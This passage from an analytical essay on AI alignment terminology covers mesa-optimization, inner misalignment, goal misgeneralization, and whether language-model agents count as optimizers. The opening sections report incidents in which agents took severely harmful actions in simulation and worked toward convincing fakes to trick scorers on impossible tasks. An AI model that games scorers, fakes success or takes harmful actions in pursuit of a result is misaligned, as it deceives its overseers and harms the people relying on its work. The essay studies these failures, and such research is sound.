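These failures look more like the consistent pursuit of a result than like a hot mess. In a simulated version of the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. If a harmful action counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the formula for error-incoherence gives:

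| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Newer models | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.7 |

The newer models have higher error-incoherence simply because they do the wrong thing less often. Their lower error rate can't explain the main result of the 2026 paper, because accuracy was similar in the long and short attempts at the same question. The incidents don't refute that paper either. They came to light because they were serious, so they don't show what share of all agent failures resemble them.

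### Is persistence enough?

Persistence is better evidence of optimization when a system finds a new method after the old one fails and drops work that doesn't help. A program that retries a failed download every minute is persistent, but it has only one method. The agents in these incidents changed methods and dropped unhelpful work, so by this standard they were optimizing. Under Flint's definition, an agent together with its tools is an optimizing system for as long as the run lasts. In Demski's terms, it is a controller with a search inside it.

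The network itself may not be an optimizer in the 2019 sense, because much of the search took place in written reasoning and, in OpenAI's case, in messages between agents. Where the search happens matters little for the inner alignment argument, which depends on a system being able to pursue a result competently in a setting its developers didn't plan for. It matters more to anyone hoping to find the objective by examining the network's parameters.

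### Goals that come from the prompt

The goals these agents pursued came, at least initially, from their prompts. As in the argument over GPT-4, it isn't obvious that such a goal can be a mesa-objective. In the number puzzle, the criterion for choosing an answer is "make 24", which the user typed. If that is the mesa-objective, it changes with every prompt and didn't come from training.

Alternatively, one can look for a criterion that stays the same across prompts, such as "do what the prompt asks" or "get a passing score". The prompt is then information, like the address a passenger gives to a taxi driver who wants to earn the fare. This fits better with "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which treats the mesa-objective as something that training produced.

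These two criteria agree on most tasks, but they can differ on an impossible one, where the user may want an honest report of failure but a convincing fake may get a better score. Many of OpenAI's agents worked toward a fake, which fits "get a passing score" better. But their instructions included the claim that other approaches would fail, so the aim of passing could also have come from the prompt.

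Researchers could separate the influence of the prompt from that of training by changing only the goal in the prompt. If an agent tries to trick the scorer both when its task is to repair software and when its task is to balance a set of accounts, that tendency comes from training. Inner alignment covers such tendencies, even if they are too loose to call objectives.

Such a tendency could still come from a fault in the rewards. If training rewarded models for tricking scorers, a model that tricks them has learned what was rewarded, and the failure is one of outer alignment. Hägele and colleagues similarly divide bias into a part that comes from missing the training objective and a part that comes from choosing the wrong one. Anthropic looked for the source of its models' biased reasoning and found no single cause. The biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning runs but did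 not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding it.

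## Did dividing the word settle the dispute?

If two people agree about everything a language-model agent did but disagree about whether it is an optimizer, their disagreement is probably at least partly about the word. In 2019 Demski and Skalse each split "optimizer" into two senses, and over the next few years other writers proposed terms to replace it. These distinctions and new terms should have ended the dispute if it had been only about the word.

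### A test for disputes about words

The philosopher William James told of some people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel on a tree trunk. The man walks around the tree, but the squirrel moves too, so the trunk always stays between them. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

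Separating meanings is hard when nobody can define the word properly. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), therefore recommends banning it. Both sides then look for something they still disagree about, using only the words that remain. It has to be part of the original dispute, so that agreeing on it, one way or the other, would bring them to agree on the original question. If they find nothing, the dispute was almost certainly about the word. (The exception is a word for an idea so basic that the language has no other way to express it. "Good" may be one, but "optimizer" surely isn't.)

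If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they ban that one as well. For "optimizer", the most likely candidates are "search", "goal" and "explicit". Chalmers also suggests replacing the banned word with numbered versions, one for each side's definition, and checking whether anyone disagrees about those.

Whether dividing the word settles the dispute depends on who is arguing. The same sentence can lead one pair of people to argue about the meaning of a word and another pair to argue about facts, and many disputes involve both.

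### Are humans mesa-optimizers?

Barnett thought humans clearly aren't mesa-optimizers by the 2019 definition, and Wei Dai disagreed. Much of their disagreement disappears without the term. Both accept that people sometimes compare plans deliberately, and Dai was willing to assume that habits and heuristics account for most of each decision.

They still disagreed about where the habits come from. In the comments on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Dai suggested that deliberate choices continually train people's heuristics, which would make deliberation the most important part even if it takes up little time. How much habits come from earlier deliberate choices is a question for psychologists, and the answer doesn't depend on what "optimizer" means.

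Barnett also predicted that extracting a consistent reward function from a human brain would be very hard. If neuroscientists did it easily, Barnett would have little reason to deny that humans have an explicit objective. But if they tried and failed, Dai wouldn't have to concede, because Dai didn't see why an objective encoded in a brain's connections had to be easy to read. So the experiment could settle the argument only if extraction turned out to be easy. They disagree partly about brains and partly about the word "explicit".

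### Can a network without search be inner-misaligned?

Barnett's other example was the feedforward network that heads for the nearest key. He counted its behavior in a maze with too many keys as an inner alignment failure, although the network doesn't search. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and called the wider problem "objective robustness". A network is *objective robust* if perfectly pursuing the objective its behavior appears to serve would give acceptable results by the standard of the base objective. It is *capability robust* if it pursues that apparent objective well in new settings. Inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness, and it applies only to networks that search.

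Splitting "misaligned" into two numbered terms makes the agreement easy to see. A network is "misaligned-1" if it has a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective, and "misaligned-2" if it competently pursues the wrong apparent objective. Neither Barnett nor Hubinger has any reason to deny that the key-seeking network is misaligned-2 but not misaligned-1.

Hubinger and Barnett had a similar argument about the lunar lander that steers toward red ground. Hubinger described its rules as an objective that changes from case to case. In *malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett replied with the example of someone instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say that this person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but it seems more natural to say that they follow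 a rule, though both descriptions predict the same career.

Dividing the word doesn't settle how well research tools would work on a network that follows a fixed list of case-by-case rules. Hubinger expected researchers to understand the list fairly easily by examining the network. Barnett expected a tool designed to find one well-defined objective to fail, especially if the rules were nested inside other rules. Someone could test this by training networks to follow such rules and asking a second team, which hasn't seen the rules, to predict what the networks will do. Whether a system could become dangerously competent without searching is a larger question, but it is also factual.

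Which kind of objective better predicts a system's behavior is also unclear. A commenter on the 2019 paper pointed out that a system may plan with a learned model of the world that is accurate only in familiar situations. Knowing its mesa-objective wouldn't then be enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar ones. One of the paper's authors agreed, but replied that knowing the mechanism at least indicates where to expect such predictions to fail.

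### Are language models optimizers?

In one online exchange, a commenter argued that ChatGPT was plausibly already a mesa-optimizer when it wrote out its reasoning. Another replied that the assistant character might be optimizing but the underlying model wasn't, because users could "jailbreak" it with prompts that made it behave like a different character.

Let "optimizer-1" mean a system that can search for a good answer to whatever its prompt asks, and "optimizer-2" a system that pursues the same outcome whatever the prompt. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the two commenters disagreed about optimizer-1. A model that tests alternatives in its written reasoning is an optimizer-1. Users' ability to jailbreak a model is evidence only about whether it is an optimizer-2.

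The factual question is how much a model's aims change with its prompt. A complete jailbreak would suggest that they change almost entirely, but a model might change its character and still work toward a passing score by any available means. For power-seeking, it also matters whether the aims that persist concern effects on the world or only the text.

### The replacement terms

Some writers stopped using "optimizer" altogether. One forum commenter did so in response to a puzzle about whether a bubble in boiling water is an optimizer if a bacterium is one. The bacterium bobs around in all directions but gradually moves toward more sugar, and the bubble bobs around but gradually moves upward. Both grow and divide along the way. The commenter called the bacterium's method a *deliberative control procedure* because the bacterium estimates the sugar concentration and changes course accordingly,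 whereas the bubble doesn't evaluate anything.

This answers the puzzle without using the word "optimizer", but others in the discussion returned to the word immediately. One said that a bacterium isn't an optimizer and that animals become optimizers by planning. When someone asked about sea cucumbers and plants, the reply began "Hm, difficult."

These are the main alternatives:

| Term | Who used it | What it picks out |
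|---|---|---|
| Agent | Orseau and colleagues, 2018 | Something whose behavior fits the pursuit of a goal better than it fits a fixed rule |
| Consequentialist | Skalse, 2019 | A system that pushes its surroundings toward some outcome |
| Malign generalization | Barnett, 2019, crediting Hjalmar Wijk | Behavior in a new setting so bad that users would have preferred complete failure |
| Objective robustness | Hubinger, 2020 | An apparent objective that remains acceptable by the standard of the base objective |
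| Goal misgeneralization | The CoinRun experimenters, 2021 | Skill that carries over to a new setting while the intended goal doesn't |
| Deliberative control procedure | A forum commenter | A process that steers by repeatedly evaluating its situation |

The term "objective robustness" didn't last long. The CoinRun experimenters used it in a forum discussion in June 2021, partly because many readers associated "inner misalignment" with mesa-optimization. They didn't want anyone to think they had demonstrated a mesa-optimizer. They weren't satisfied with the term, and their paper uses "goal misgeneralization" instead.

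They had also found a problem with the definitions. Hubinger defines a system's apparent objective as the one that a perfect method would infer from its behavior. Suppose a maze agent gets lost and walks in circles. If the method assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, it will infer that the agent wants to walk in circles, which the agent does perfectly. No system could then fail at its own objective, so every system would be capability robust. If the method allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which behaviors are mistakes and which reflect odd preferences. The experimenters concluded that failures lie on a spectrum from lost skill to a wrong goal.

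"Goal misgeneralization" became the standard term in research papers. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in 2022, and it was still appearing in titles in 2025. It suits experimenters because they can apply it without looking inside a network, although they need some way to tell whether the skill survived. Shah and colleagues provisionally proposed that a model has a capability in a new setting if someone can get it to perform the task well there with little tuning compared with training from scratch. By this test, a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin can still play if brief extra training gets it to collect the coin.

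"Malign generalization" and "deliberative control procedure" seem to have stayed mostly on the forums where people proposed them. "Consequentialist" is still common there, but writers sometimes have to explain that they don't mean the ethical theory. "Agent" is very common, mainly because it now also means a language model connected to tools. That makes it a poor replacement for "optimizer", since connecting a model to tools doesn't show that it pursues anything.

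"Mesa-optimization" also remains in use, but machine-learning researchers now often use it as von Oswald and colleagues do, to mean fitting a small model to the data in a prompt.

### How people used the words in 2025 and 2026

Researchers deliberately trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, and in 2025 a reader of the study asked whether the result was a mesa-optimizer. The reader had thought these were still basically theoretical. Another commenter answered that every large language model since GPT-3 has been one, at least in a weak sense, because they all learn from their prompts. In 2026, Hägele and colleagues wrote that language models are not optimizers until they undergo reinforcement learning. Both could be right, because the commenter meant learning within a prompt and Hägele and colleagues meant steering toward a fixed target.

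People still disagreed about what "inner misalignment" meant, too. Researchers who follow the 2019 paper need evidence of a mesa-optimizer before they use the term, while others apply it to any system that competently does the wrong thing in a new setting. Another recent usage limits it to one design, in which an AI system plans with a learned model of the world and receives rewards for its outward behavior. *Levels of goals and alignment* describes how confusing this is for a newcomer. The essay's author would hear about a case of inner misalignment, wonder how anyone had established that a mesa-optimizer was present, and find out much later that the speaker had never meant there was one.

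In June 2026 the forum question *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* asked whether there was an accepted threshold between the two or whether it depended on the observer. The answer was that nobody has settled this exactly. Its rough standard, essentially Flint's, was how reliably a system reaches a target despite different starting points and obstacles. By that standard a pretrained language model is less of an optimizer than AlphaGo, which always plays to win.

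This answer is sensible, but it doesn't mention internal search, the condition the 2019 definition depends on. Someone who learned the word from this answer would misunderstand much of the 2019 paper.

Another proposal was to add "-like" to doubtful words, so that a chatbot would show "deception-like behavior" until someone had proved that it could deceive. A commenter asked when writers could drop the suffix, since nobody says that a bomb exhibited explosion-like behavior. The proposer gave two conditions. Another commenter thought that the most advanced language models already met both, so the dispute over the word "deception" became a dispute over what counted as proof.

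### Did the split work?

The best evidence that dividing the word worked is that people can now state the important arguments without using "optimizer", and accept them without deciding what an optimizer is. The inner alignment argument depends on a system staying competent in a new setting but using its competence for the wrong goal. Researchers who study game-playing networks can report separately whether a network represents future moves, compares them and evaluates them. Chalmers similarly recommends answering questions such as "What is a belief?" by deciding what role the thing has to play, then finding out what can play it. Different things may fill different roles, so one word doesn't have to cover them all.

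Dividing the word did not settle the dispute, and most people didn't adopt the new vocabulary consistently. One researcher who nominated the 2019 work for a community review credited it with starting an important conversation, but also blamed it for "significant confusion" about what counts as mesa-optimization. The dispute continued in 2025 and 2026, after six years of clarification.

Part of the reason may be that people hear the word as a warning. Chalmers notes that disputes over words such as "torture" can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts, because the label affects people's attitudes. "Mesa-optimizer" has come to have a similar effect. One commenter complained that people often use it as shorthand for a *misaligned* mesa-optimizer, and then say there is no evidence that any exist. To someone who uses the word that way, "GPT-3 is a mesa-optimizer" is an alarming claim, even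 if the speaker means only that the model can learn from examples.

Dividing the word resolves a particular argument quickly when both sides are willing to use the distinction, but it hasn't changed how most people talk. It also can't answer the factual questions, such as whether dangerous competence requires search.

### The case for one broad term

Demski, who had helped to divide the word, later argued for a broad definition. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski calls search an "incredibly ambiguous" concept and describes a continuum from trying everything to remembering the answer. For example, suppose a shop sells $70-p$ mugs a day at a price of $p$ dollars, and each mug costs it $10. Its daily profit is $(p-10)(70-p)$, which is highest at $40. A program could set the price in any of these ways:

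- calculate the profit at every whole-dollar price up to $70
- try only prices that seem promising, such as those close to last year's
- repeatedly discard the half of the range that can't contain the best price
- set the slope of the profit, $80-2p$, to zero and solve for $p$
- follow a few rules, such as charging $40 on most days and $45 during festivals
- look up the date in a list of prices

The first program clearly searches and the last clearly doesn't, but it is hard to say where in between searching stops. Demski proposes including them all, because the purpose of inner alignment is to prevent bad consequences, whatever algorithm produces them. If systems that don't search turn out to be less dangerous, they are just an easier case to guard against.

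This is a good argument for a broad definition of the *problem*. A developer who finds no search inside a network should not conclude that the network is safe. It is a weaker argument for a broad definition of "optimizer", because some conclusions depend on the mechanism. If the cost of a mug doubles, the price on the list will stay at $40, while a program that recalculates the profit will raise the price to $45.

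Richard Ngo proposed instead calling any capable trained system a "competent policy", and adding that it searches, or that it learns as it runs, where that is true. This term covers everything Demski wanted to include, but a writer whose argument relies on search has to say so. Ngo also began to doubt whether the vocabulary of mesa-optimization was useful at all. It depends on a clear line between the training process and the finished network, and Ngo asked whether it would still make sense to call a network a mesa-optimizer if training updated it every minute or every hour.
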